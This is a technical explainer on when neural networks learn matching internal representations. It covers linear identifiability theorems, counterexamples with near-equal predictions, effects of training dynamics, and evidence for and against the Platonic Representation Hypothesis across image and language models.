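Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem in 2020 on models that are small by today's standards. They began with a simulation in which all the assumptions held. They drew points from a two-dimensional bell curve, divided them radially into 18 classes, and trained a network to predict the class. They then replaced the original labels with that network's predictions, so that another network of the same architecture could represent the data exactly. They trained two new networks on this task from different random starts, adding 20 inputs of pure noise to make it harder. The representations had two dimensions, so 18 classes were more than enough for the theorem. The average CCA correlation between the two networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

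The second experiment used contrastive learning on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Given a patch from the top half of an image, the model had to identify the patch from the bottom half of the same image among distractors from other images. Separate networks encoded the top and bottom patches, each as a vector with 64 entries. Linear similarity between pairs of independently trained models increased during training. It was also higher when the models had more training data, and when they had more hidden units per layer (varied from 64 to 8,192).

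For language, they compared the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. For every pair of models, they applied SVCCA to the last hidden layer and three earlier layers. The last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than the earlier ones.

The simulation confirms that ordinary training can come close to the theoretical result when the assumptions hold. The CIFAR-10 trends are harder to interpret. Larger models trained on more data probably have more similar output probabilities, and the theorem could explain why their representations are more similar too. But the researchers measured the similarity of the representations, not the similarity of the output probabilities, and anything else that makes good networks alike would produce the same trend.

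The GPT-2 result is more specific, because the theorem is specifically about the last layer. All layers of one model have the same width, so CCA's tendency to score wide layers highly can't easily explain why their scores differ. However, the four GPT-2 models do not meet the theorem's conditions, because they differ in how well they predict text and so their probabilities cannot be equal. They also differ in width, but the version by Marconato and colleagues allows this. The experiment therefore shows approximate agreement in a case where the theorem guarantees none. Roeder and colleagues left supervised classifiers trained on real images for future work.

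### Roots in the separation of mixed signals

The theorem grew out of independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering hidden signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from several microphones in a room. Chen and colleagues recount that ICA can do this for linear mixtures if the signals are independent and do not follow a bell curve. Recovering signals from arbitrary nonlinear mixtures requires further information about them, beyond their independence.

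Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used time as the additional information. They divided a recording into segments and trained a network to tell which segment each data point came from. If the statistics of the hidden signals change over time, applying linear ICA to the features learned for this task recovers each signal up to a transformation specific to that signal. They described this as the first identifiability result for nonlinear ICA that was rigorous, constructive and very general.

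*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) uses other observed variables in place of time. A network learns to distinguish real pairs of a data point and an auxiliary value from mismatched pairs. One of the paper's theorems, which Roeder and colleagues regard as the closest precursor to their own, shows that a class of such models recovers the true hidden variables up to a linear map and a shift. Khemakhem and colleagues reached a similar result in 2020 for energy-based models, which assign a score to each combination of an input and a condition. Chen and colleagues credit Khemakhem and colleagues with introducing linear identifiability.

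The earlier theorem assumed that the mapping between the hidden variables and the data was invertible, and that the model was a two-way classifier flexible enough to approximate any function. Roeder and colleagues needed neither assumption because they dropped the hidden variables. Their result therefore applies to GPT-2, but its conclusion is different. Two networks that satisfy the theorem have representations that agree up to a linear map, but both could misrepresent whatever produced the data. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between training runs *statistical identifiability* and recovery of the true hidden variables *structural identifiability*.

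### From agreement to recovering the truth

Later work reintroduced the hidden variables and showed that some contrastive methods restrict the linear map further. In many of these methods, one network encodes both the input and the candidates, so g is the same function as f. The matrices A and (Aᵀ)⁻¹ must then be equal, so AᵀA is the identity matrix and A is orthogonal. If two such models assign the same probabilities and divide their scores by the same constant, their representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

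*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proved that a contrastive model can recover the hidden factors behind its data up to a linear map. The proof assumes that these factors, such as an object's position and colour, correspond to a point z on a sphere, with all points equally likely. It also assumes that an unknown process turns z into the observed data, with different points always producing different data. Finally, it assumes that the two points behind a matching pair lie close together, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere.

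The proof has three steps. As the number of distractors grows without limit, minimising the contrastive loss becomes equivalent to matching the true distribution of pairs. A model that matches this distribution must preserve the inner products between hidden factors, up to a constant. A map of the sphere that preserves inner products is orthogonal, so the encoder recovers the hidden factors up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

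Zimmermann and colleagues accept that real data are unlikely to fit these assumptions exactly, but report that the recovered factors stayed close to a linear function of the true ones even when the mismatch was severe. Nelson and colleagues object that nobody can check the assumption about matching pairs without the true factors, which are unavailable in practice.

Reizinger and colleagues extended the approach to ordinary classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. In their model of the data, each class c has a vector v_c on the sphere, and the hidden factors z of its members cluster around it. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of class c as

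p(c given x) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z)

where κ measures how tightly the classes cluster. This has the same form as a network's output probabilities, with z as the representation and κv_c as the unembeddings. We can therefore treat the truth as the second model in the proof. A classifier that learns these probabilities perfectly must have a representation that is a linear function of z, provided that the class vectors are varied enough.

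Their simulations tested how well this works with finite data. They trained classifiers on 1,000 samples from 100 classes, then fit a linear map from the learned representation to the true factors and scored it on held-out data. R² was 99.8% with 5 factors, 97.2% with 10 and 82.1% with 20. A hundred classes are enough for 20 dimensions, so the decline probably reflects the difficulty of learning rather than a failure of the diversity condition. When the classes clustered very tightly, R² with 5 factors fell to 65.5%.

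Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to name the category of an object in simple images, then tried to read other properties from the last representation with a linear map. In Shapes 3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the predicted object size had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 when predicted from the raw pixels. For classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, they could read most of the human-annotated properties with better than chance accuracy. They could also read some of these properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, from the pixels or from an untrained network.

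These results fit the idea that classifiers represent the factors behind their data linearly, but the theorem does not explain all of them. dSprites, another of the image sets, has only three classes of shape, which give at most two independent differences, and a shape's position has no bearing on its class. Yet linear predictions of both horizontal and vertical position from a 512-dimensional network had a correlation of 0.99 with the true positions. Predictions from the raw pixels already reached 0.92, so much of this information was easy to extract before any training. The network could have discarded it without classifying shapes any worse, so the architecture or the training process must explain why it did not.

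## Can two equally accurate models still represent the data differently?

They can, even when their output probabilities are almost identical. The theorem in the previous section assumes exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models don't reach in practice. How much their representations can differ depends on how we measure the gap between their probabilities.

### Almost the same predictions

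The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models with probabilities p and p′, it is

KL = average over x of Σ p(y given x) · log[p(y given x) / p′(y given x)]

where the sum runs over the outputs y. KL is zero only if the probabilities are equal. It is also closely tied to training. If a model learns from data that follow p, its KL from p is the amount by which its cross-entropy loss exceeds the best possible loss.

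Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be as small as we like while no linear map connects their representations. A small version of their construction has four labels in two dimensions. In the first model, the unembeddings have length ρ and point east for "cat", north for "dog", west for "car" and south for "truck". Each photograph's representation has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's unembedding. The second model swaps the directions for "dog" and "car" in both the unembeddings and the representations.

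No linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In the first model, the midpoint between the cats and the cars is also the midpoint between the dogs and the trucks. A linear map would preserve this, even with a shift added, but in the second model the two midpoints differ. If the labels are equally common, the average CCA correlation between the two models is 0.5.

For a photograph of a cat, both models give "cat" a score of ρ. The first gives "dog" 0 and "car" −ρ, and the second gives "dog" −ρ and "car" 0. With ρ = 5, both models assign "cat" a probability of 98.7%, and the KL divergence between them is 0.033. With ρ = 10, the probability is 99.99% and the KL divergence is about 0.0005. Changing ρ does not change either model's representations, so CCA is still 0.5.

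KL falls because it multiplies each log-ratio by the output's probability. As ρ grows, the disagreement about "dog" grows in proportion to ρ, but the probability of "dog" shrinks exponentially. At ρ = 10, the log-odds of "dog" against "car" are 10 in one model and −10 in the other, yet neither model ever gives either label a probability above 0.005%. The exact theorem recovers the representation from log-odds, where an unlikely output counts as much as a likely one.

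The general proof works in any number of dimensions M ≥ 2, with at least M + 1 outputs. Nielsen and colleagues also simulated a pair of models whose representations had almost no linear relation. As they increased the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the average CCA correlation never rose above 0.001.

The same construction works when each training input has only one label. Both models' cross-entropy loss can then come arbitrarily close to zero, so even a nearly perfect fit does not guarantee similar representations. The construction proves that such pairs of models exist but does not show how often training produces them.

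### Differences between trained models

Nielsen and colleagues looked for similar rearrangements in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with a two-dimensional final representation. Images with the same label clustered together. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one training run, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their average CCA correlation was only 0.55.

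The KL between these two models was about 1.1, which is not tiny, so the pair shows that two models with the same loss can differ in both their predictions and their representations. The two-dimensional representation probably also encouraged rearrangements, since each of the ten clusters around the circle has only two immediate neighbours. "Truck" and "automobile" were neighbours in every run, so the arrangement was not arbitrary. This is plausibly because some photographs are hard to assign to one of the two, so both labels get a substantial probability and KL does constrain their log-odds.

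Distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, gives a more direct test. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* compares students trained to minimise KL divergence with students trained to minimise the squared difference between their scores and the teacher's. The table gives averages over five teachers with five students each.

| Data | Accuracy, KL-trained | Accuracy, score-trained | CCA with teacher, KL-trained | CCA with teacher, score-trained |
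|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 classes | 48.0% | 49.3% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Generated bird images, 33 classes | 93% | 92% | 0.42 | 0.99 |

This difference affected how well a linear classifier could identify an attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest, which the teacher had learned to represent. The classifier was right 92% of the time using the teacher's representation and 72% of the time using the score-trained students'. Using the KL-trained students' representations, it was right only 6% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing, even though those students were slightly better at naming the class.

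However, on the synthetic and bird data, the score-trained students also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the KL-trained students did. The KL-trained students could therefore have matched the teacher's probabilities more closely, and part of the gap may be due to one objective being harder to optimise than the other.

### Distances that do limit the difference

A distance between models that guarantees similar representations must be sensitive to differences on unlikely outputs. Nielsen and colleagues constructed one from log-probabilities. For each output, they divide each model's log-probabilities by the standard deviation of that output's log-odds, then measure how much the difference between the two models varies across inputs. They make the same comparison with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged. The distance is essentially the largest of these values, so a single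 badly matched output makes it large, however improbable that output is.

If this distance is at most ε, then

dissimilarity of the representations ≤ 2Mε

where M is again the number of dimensions. The dissimilarity score runs from 0 to 1, and 0 means that an invertible linear map connects the representations. The bound is vacuous unless ε is below 1/(2M), because otherwise it only limits the score to 1 or more. The threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, so the bound limits its dissimilarity to 6.2, which is no limit at all. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since the measured dissimilarity grew more slowly than 2Mε.

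The later paper on logit distance, whose name comes from "logits", another word for scores, has a simpler bound. We subtract each model's average score for an input from all its scores for that input. Let d² be the squared difference between the two models' scores, summed over outputs and averaged over inputs. Then

average CCA correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's scores along the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. If one direction of the representation barely affects the scores, μ is small and even a small score difference leaves that direction poorly determined. In the four-label example, d² grows with ρ while KL vanishes, so this distance correctly registers the exchange.

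### What a hidden layer is free to do

These results concern only the last representation. Earlier layers have more freedom, which Braun and colleagues analysed in two-layer linear networks. These networks have no activation function, so the hidden layer is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h.

Suppose the input is (x₁, x₂) and the correct output is x₁. Each of these networks gives the right answer for every input:

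| Hidden layer | Output weights | Sum of all squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| (x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| (10x₁, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 100.01 |
| (0.6x₁, 0.8x₁) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 |

A network can stretch its representation and compensate in the output weights, and a linear map can undo the stretch. A network can also keep information that the task doesn't need, such as x₂, and ignore it at the output. A linear map can convert its representation, (x₁, x₂), to that of a network that drops x₂, (x₁, 0), but no linear map can do the reverse.

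Braun and colleagues derived equations for every weight setting that reaches the lowest possible error in such a network. Most of these settings place few limits on the hidden representation. But if we also require the smallest possible sum of squared weights, all the remaining settings have the same hidden representation up to a rotation or reflection. In the example, this requirement excludes both the unused x₂ and the stretch by 10. Requiring the smallest sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights instead also leaves only rotations and reflections. The two requirements can lead to different representations, so two networks are only sure to have the same representation, up to a rotation or reflection, if both meet the same requirement.

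Performance on new data and robustness to input noise both depend only on the product W₂W₁. The hidden layer can therefore change without affecting either, as long as the output weights compensate. Noise in the weights, however, raises the expected error in proportion to the squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights, provided the noise in each layer has a suitable scale. Networks that are as robust as possible to weight noise must therefore satisfy the second requirement, so they agree up to a rotation or reflection.

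The analysis also shows a weakness in using regression to test whether two networks compute the same function. In simulations, R² depended mainly on how much irrelevant information each network kept. A representation that kept nearly everything predicted other representations well, even those of networks that computed a different function.

The exact results cover two-layer linear networks with squared error. For nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues have only partial evidence. They added redundant neurons to networks trained on handwritten digits, or rescaled existing neurons, without changing the function the networks compute. The altered networks lost accuracy faster when noise was added to their weights. Braun and colleagues did not study which solution training finds.

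### Which solution does training find?

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) compares two linear networks of any depth, which may differ in both width and depth. The networks see the same data through different invertible linear transformations, a simple model of two kinds of data about the same things, and each sits between its own fixed linear layers. At almost all weight settings with the lowest loss, the two networks' representations do not match, even after a rotation. This is because inserting any invertible matrix followed by its inverse between two layers can change the representation without changing the output.

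Their explanation of which of these settings training reaches relies on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Because its steps are not infinitely small, SGD behaves approximately as if the loss included a small penalty on the squared gradient for individual examples. Changing two neighbouring layers in opposite ways leaves the loss the same but changes the gradients. For example, halving the hidden activations and doubling the next layer's weights shrinks the gradient for those weights and increases the gradient for the earlier layer's weights. The penalty is smallest when the two gradients are balanced.

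Ziyin and Chuang prove that at this balance, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. This result is closely related to Braun and colleagues'. In a two-layer network without the fixed outer layers, and with equal, independent noise in every output, the penalty reduces to a weighted sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared output weights. The weighting changes only the overall scale of the solution, so SGD favours the same representations as optimising for robustness to weight noise does.

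Weight decay, a common training technique that penalises the squared weights, is one of several conditions under which the agreement fails. Braun and colleagues found that networks with the smallest weights have matching representations, but they compared networks with identical inputs. If one network's inputs are stretched, it can use smaller input weights, and the balance between its layers changes. In these linear networks, the representations then no longer match up to a rotation, but an invertible linear map still connects them, because with the smallest weights each hidden layer keeps only the information that the output needs.

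Infinitely small training steps also break the agreement, because the penalty disappears and the layers keep the balance they had at the random start. Stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum can also break it, as can giving each network relevant information that the other lacks.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) introduced the theorem in *Neural Thermodynamics* and tested it on six-layer networks trained on transformed images of digits. They found the predicted alignment between all pairs of hidden layers, both in linear networks and in networks with a smooth nonlinear activation. Two large image models trained on ImageNet were also aligned, but not perfectly.

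The theorem is weak evidence about ordinary networks. It assumes that training reaches the minimum of the penalised loss, and that the errors remaining at that minimum are random noise unrelated to the inputs. It also implies that all the hidden layers of one network are alike, which is false of many real networks. If the hidden layers had been alike in the image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues retrained, the researchers could not have matched the layers by depth.

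### Traces of earlier training

If SGD always erased the effects of earlier training, two networks that finished with the same training should end up alike. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested this with 20 pairs of small image networks. Both networks in a pair started from identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order.

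After 10,000 steps of this shared training, the two groups had average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5%. Mutlu measured the difference between their representations as 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, so 0 would mean perfect agreement. The difference averaged 0.153, and it was 0.190 in five pairs that continued to 50,000 steps. It also appeared when the two earlier phases used upright and rotated images of all ten digits, so it did not depend on learning separate sets of digits.

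This shows that the order of training can have lasting effects, but not that the representations differ by more than a linear map, because CKA also falls when one representation is a stretched copy of the other. New linear classifiers trained on the two representations, with 500 examples per digit, differed in accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Information about the digits was therefore about equally accessible in both, but other information may still have differed.

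The networks also disagreed on 2.74% of test images. Their error rates add up to only 2.91%, so they made mostly different mistakes. Because their predictions differ, the exact theorem would not apply even to their final layers. We also can't tell whether a score of 0.153 is unusually high without comparing it to scores for pairs that differ only in their random starts.

The difference persists, which is still a problem for any simple claim that SGD erases a network's history. It may persist because the labels of handwritten digits contain little noise. Once a network fits nearly all of them, the gradients for individual examples are small, and so is the penalty that is supposed to make networks more alike.

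### What the exact theorem needs

Accuracy alone can't explain why trained networks often agree as well as they do. Capacity may help explain it. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, to classify points in a plane by angle, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. For wider networks, the distance between their probabilities was smaller on average and varied less, and their representations were more similar. Roeder and colleagues had earlier found that contrastive models with more hidden units also agree better. But both experiments used small networks, and neither explains why width helps.

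Another candidate is a limit on the size of the representations and unembeddings. The construction with vanishing KL needs ever longer unembeddings, so a limit would rule out its extreme cases. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* makes this precise. Limited sizes mean that every output has at least some minimum probability τ, and if τ is below 1/3 in both models, then

d² ≤ (4 log(τ)² / τ) · KL

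A small enough KL guarantees similar representations, but it may have to be extremely small. If the least likely token has a probability of one in a billion, the bound multiplies KL by about 1.7 trillion. A better proof wouldn't improve the bound much, because its dependence on τ is close to the best possible. Limiting the size of the vectors is therefore unlikely, by itself, to explain the agreement between language models.

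That makes the training process the most promising candidate, though also the least understood. The theorems for linear networks show that favouring small weights, small activations or small gradients can select matching hidden layers from many equally accurate alternatives. No comparable theorem covers realistic nonlinear classifiers or language models, so the evidence that training favours agreement in them comes from measuring trained networks.

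## Do models trained on different data and modalities converge as they grow?

Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that they do. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" represent the same kind of object, so a network that models images well and one that models text well should capture some of the same structure. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The shadows correspond to training data.

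The theorem on linear identifiability can't support this conclusion, because an image model and a language model have different inputs. Under the hypothesis, agreement should also increase as models become larger and learn more tasks, but the theorem does not cover growth.

### Evidence from images and captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. They measured each model's capability by training linear classifiers on its representation for 19 tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by performance and measured the neighbour overlap within each group, using the ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places. The overlap was greater among the more capable models than among the weaker ones.

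However, some of the disagreement among weak models may come from unusual training images rather than low capability. Forty-nine of the models were small networks with the same architecture and the same type of objective, trained on different image collections, many of them synthetic.

The second comparison, between vision models and language models, used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image-caption pair, the researchers found the ten nearest images in the vision model's representation and the ten nearest captions in the language model's, and counted how many pairs were on both lists. Language models that predicted web text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also shared more neighbours with the language models. CLIP, which was trained on images together with their captions, scored highest,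 but its scores fell after further training on image labels alone.

The best score was only 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption had on average 1.6 of their ten neighbours in common. Unrelated representations would share about 0.1 of ten, or slightly more because the researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The agreement is therefore above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or reflects major differences.

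Captions omit most of what an image contains, which could explain part of the gap. To test this, Huh and colleagues took photographs with very detailed descriptions and had a language model summarise each description at several lengths. Overlap was higher with longer captions. This fits the idea that two models' representations can match only on information that both inputs contain, but it doesn't show that a long enough caption would close the gap.

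The trend also depends on how similarity is measured. It became clearer as Huh and colleagues counted fewer neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after correcting for chance, the trend remains for neighbour overlap but largely disappears for CKA.

### Three proposed pressures

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for convergence. First, every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text arguably involves a great many tasks. Second, if there is a best representation, two large networks can both come close to it, whereas two small ones may miss it and settle on different substitutes. Third, networks tend to find simple fits to the data, even though a large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways. Huh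 and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

The first pressure, training on more tasks, can narrow the choice of representation only up to an invertible linear map, because a linear readout can compensate for any stretch of the representation. Selecting one of the stretched versions takes something like the third pressure, as in the results on two-layer linear networks with the smallest possible weights. The capacity argument assumes that different objectives have similar best solutions, which is part of what the hypothesis is meant to explain.

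The pressures also don't apply to every system. Huh and colleagues accept that a program for predicting protein structures may have little in common with one for keeping a car in its lane, and they limit their argument to systems that must perform well on many tasks.

### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument about where the convergence might end. They imagine a world that consists of a sequence of separate events, some of which tend to occur close together in time. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this tendency:

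PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a pair of nearby events consists of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. For example, suppose scarlet and orange each make up 10% of events. If they were unrelated, scarlet followed by orange would make up 1% of nearby pairs. If it actually makes up 2%, the PMI is log 2, or 0.69.

Now suppose a contrastive learner receives a mixture of real nearby pairs and random pairs, and has to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a pair is real are proportional to P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)). The learner uses the inner product of the two representations as its estimate of the log-odds, so if it is flexible enough to make the best possible estimate,

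f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

where c depends only on the proportion of real pairs in the mixture.

The argument extends to different modalities if each event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share an image or a caption. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them, and the same is true of captions. An image learner and a text learner therefore have the same PMI values to fit, and they arrive at the same inner products apart from the constant. Subtracting each representation's average over the events removes the constant. The inner products are then equal, so an orthogonal map relates the two representations, which means they match up to a rotation or reflection.

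To check this on real data, Huh and colleagues calculated how often pixel colours occur close together in small photographs and used the PMI values to arrange the colours in space. They also arranged 20 colour words by their distances in two language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colour similarity.

### Where the argument fails

Real observations do not correspond one-to-one with events. Suppose scarlet, crimson and orange each make up 10% of events. Scarlet followed by orange makes up 2% of nearby pairs and crimson followed by orange 0.5%, so their PMI values with orange are 0.69 and −0.69. If captions call both scarlet and crimson "red", a text learner finds a single word with a PMI of 0.22 with "orange". The text learner then has one vector for the two colours while the image learner has two, so no rotation can match their representations exactly.

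Huh and colleagues give less artificial examples. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". For such cases, they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the information two inputs share limits how closely their representations can agree.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise four further problems:

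- The PMI values may differ between data sets and modalities.
- A representation with a few thousand dimensions can reproduce a table covering billions of items only if the table has a very simple structure. Inner products also can't produce every possible table. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact fit exists if each event occurs near itself often enough, but admit that their condition is somewhat strict.
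- Models such as CLIP adjust the scale of their scores during training, which changes the best solution.
- It is unclear why the argument should apply to models that are not contrastive learners, such as ordinary language models.

The last problem is the most serious for the evidence. All the language models compared with vision models were trained to predict the next token, so the mathematical argument does not directly explain the trend that Huh and colleagues measured.

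### A different claim from the linear theorem

As earlier examples showed, neighbour overlap does not test for a linear map, so a score of 0.16 is not evidence for or against one between image and language models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The idealised argument predicts agreement on all distances, the strictest test in their ranking, but the evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest.

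The two claims also concern different vectors. The linear theorem is about the last layer's vector at the position where a language model predicts the next token. Huh and colleagues averaged the vectors for all the tokens in a caption and chose whichever layers agreed best. When they used only the last token, they found no strong agreement.

| Claim or result | What the models have in common | Type of agreement |
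|---|---|---|
| Linear identifiability theorem | Inputs, possible outputs and output probabilities | An invertible linear map |
| Co-occurrence argument | Events, each observed one-to-one | A rotation or reflection, after centring |
| Comparison of vision and language models | Pairs of images and captions | More shared neighbours in better models |

### A theorem for paired views

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proved a version of the hypothesis for another kind of training. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of inputs that count as views of the same thing, such as two captions of one photograph. It learns to give both inputs in a pair similar representations, while a second term in the loss stops it from giving every input the same vector.

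The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, which each modality maps one-to-one to its own observations. The networks train separately, but their training pairs connect the same states with the same probabilities. Both networks reach the lowest possible loss, and the solution with that loss is unique up to a rotation or reflection.

The proof needs one substitution. Let g(z) be the caption of state z and f the text network, so that h(z) = f(g(z)) is the vector for that state. The loss depends only on the vectors of paired states and on how the vectors are distributed overall, so we can write it in terms of h without mentioning captions. The same substitution for images gives the same problem. If that problem has only one solution up to a rotation or reflection, the two networks' vectors for each state must match up to a rotation or reflection.

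The requirement of a single solution is the demanding part. Balestriero and LeCun prove that it holds under one condition if the k entries of h have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with one another. In that case

average ‖h(z) − h(z′)‖² = 2k − 2 Σ average of hⱼ(z)hⱼ(z′)

where z and z′ are paired states and the sum runs over the k entries. Minimising this means finding the k uncorrelated features on which paired states agree best. The condition is that the kth feature must be strictly better than the next one. If the two were equally good, one network could choose the first and another network the second.

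A second theorem limits how much the representations can differ when the pairs in two modalities connect slightly different states. The limit is tighter when the pairs are more alike across modalities and the gap after the kth feature is larger.

The choice of pairs therefore matters. Two captions of a scene by different people share little except the scene, but two parts of one caption also share the writer's wording. If the wording is easier to predict than some features of the scene, the text network will use some of its dimensions for wording, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in an image network. Next-token prediction also relates parts of a single document, so Balestriero and LeCun predict that language models have the same weakness, though their theorem about wording does not cover next-token training. They also note that an ideal next-token model's representation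 is determined at best up to an invertible linear map, as in the earlier theorem.

### The 109-million-parameter text model

To test the prediction, Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders with 109 million parameters on text describing 940 million web images. Each image had its original web description and two captions from an image-captioning model. They compared the encoders with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, on the 1,024 Wikipedia images.

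| Text model | Neighbour overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| 109M parameters, pairs of texts about the same image | 0.184 |
| 109M parameters, next-token prediction on the same texts | 0.111 |
| 109M parameters, pairs of altered copies of one text | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.154 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.151 |

The first three rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in training method. Training that paired texts about the same image produced about two thirds more overlap than next-token prediction. Changing the training method can therefore also increase agreement, perhaps more efficiently than increasing model size.

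The comparison with the large language models is less clear. The captioning model processes images with CLIP, which was trained on images and text together, so its captions carry information from that training. In a smaller experiment, replacing the captions with text-only paraphrases of the web descriptions reduced the overlap from 0.107 to 0.060. One additional training run with a different setting reached only 0.121 on the main test. None of the experiments satisfies the theorem's assumptions exactly. DINOv2, for instance, learned from crops of the same photograph, not from different photographs of the same scene.

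Unlike neighbour overlap, another of their tests looks for a rotation between the two representations. They fitted one on 30,000 images with captions and used it to search for each image's caption among 1,000 new ones. The correct caption came first for 47.8% of images with the paired-text model and 33.5% with the next-token model, compared with 0.1% for guessing. This is strong evidence of shared linear structure across modalities, but a caption can come first without being close to its image, as long as the other 999 are farther away. In a related experiment with a smaller text model, the average cosine similarity between an image and its caption was only about 0.3 after the rotation, so the two representations were far from equal.

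An experiment with video clips varied how training pairs were chosen for both image and text models. The image models learned either from different frames of a clip or from crops of one frame, and the text models either from different captions or from parts of one caption. Overlap was highest, at 0.067, when both models learned from different observations of the same clip, and lowest, at 0.039, when neither did. But DINOv2, which learned from crops, agreed more with the image model that also learned from crops. Agreement thus depends partly on which inputs each training method treats as the same, not only on the world the data describe.

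### An explanation from shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues look for the source of agreement in the relation between objects and their attributes. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog runs on the beach" both involve an animal, for example, and perhaps sand and movement. They propose that every model represents an input roughly as a sum:

f(x) = Σ m(x, a)v(a) + noise

The sum runs over the attributes a that x has. The list of attributes is the same for every model, but each model has its own directions v(a) and strengths m(x, a). This builds on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode concepts as directions in their representation spaces.

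If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the inner product of two representations depends mainly on the attributes that the inputs share. Suppose each input has four attributes, all with strength 0.5. Two inputs with three attributes in common have an inner product of 0.75, and two with one in common have an inner product of 0.25. A model with somewhat different strengths would give different values but probably still place the first pair closer together. This would explain why models agree more on which inputs are neighbours than on exact distances.

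To test the idea, the researchers compared 30 representations of captioned photographs from vision, language and combined models. For each one, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a representation from a few active features out of a possible 16,384. For most pairs of models, neighbour overlap was higher between these features than between the original representations, especially across modalities. But the researchers also removed features that were active on more than 10% of inputs, which may account for part of the gain. Subtracting each model's average representation alone increased the overlap for every pair.

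The noise term also implies that two models should agree more on common words, because these appear more often in training and so should be represented more accurately. Bangachev and colleagues confirmed this for English words. The drop in overlap for rarer words was roughly proportional to one over the square root of word frequency, which is how random error usually depends on the amount of data. The pattern persisted when they used only words of a single token or a single part of speech. Noise also offers a simple explanation for why agreement grows with scale, since models trained on more data have less noisy representations.

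"Linear" here describes how each model combines attributes, and does not guarantee a linear map between models. If a model represents more attributes than it has dimensions, a linear map can be chosen to match only as many independent directions as there are dimensions. Those matches determine where the map sends all the other directions, which may not match the second model's. Differences in strength can also prevent a linear match. The account therefore explains shared neighbours better than linear equivalence. The largest models used to test it had about four billion parameters.

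### Does "reality" belong in the hypothesis?

Several critics accept that representations are becoming more alike but dispute what Huh and colleagues conclude from this about reality. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues conflate: that representations share a structure, that they increasingly share it, that the structure is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They defend the first claim and reject the last.

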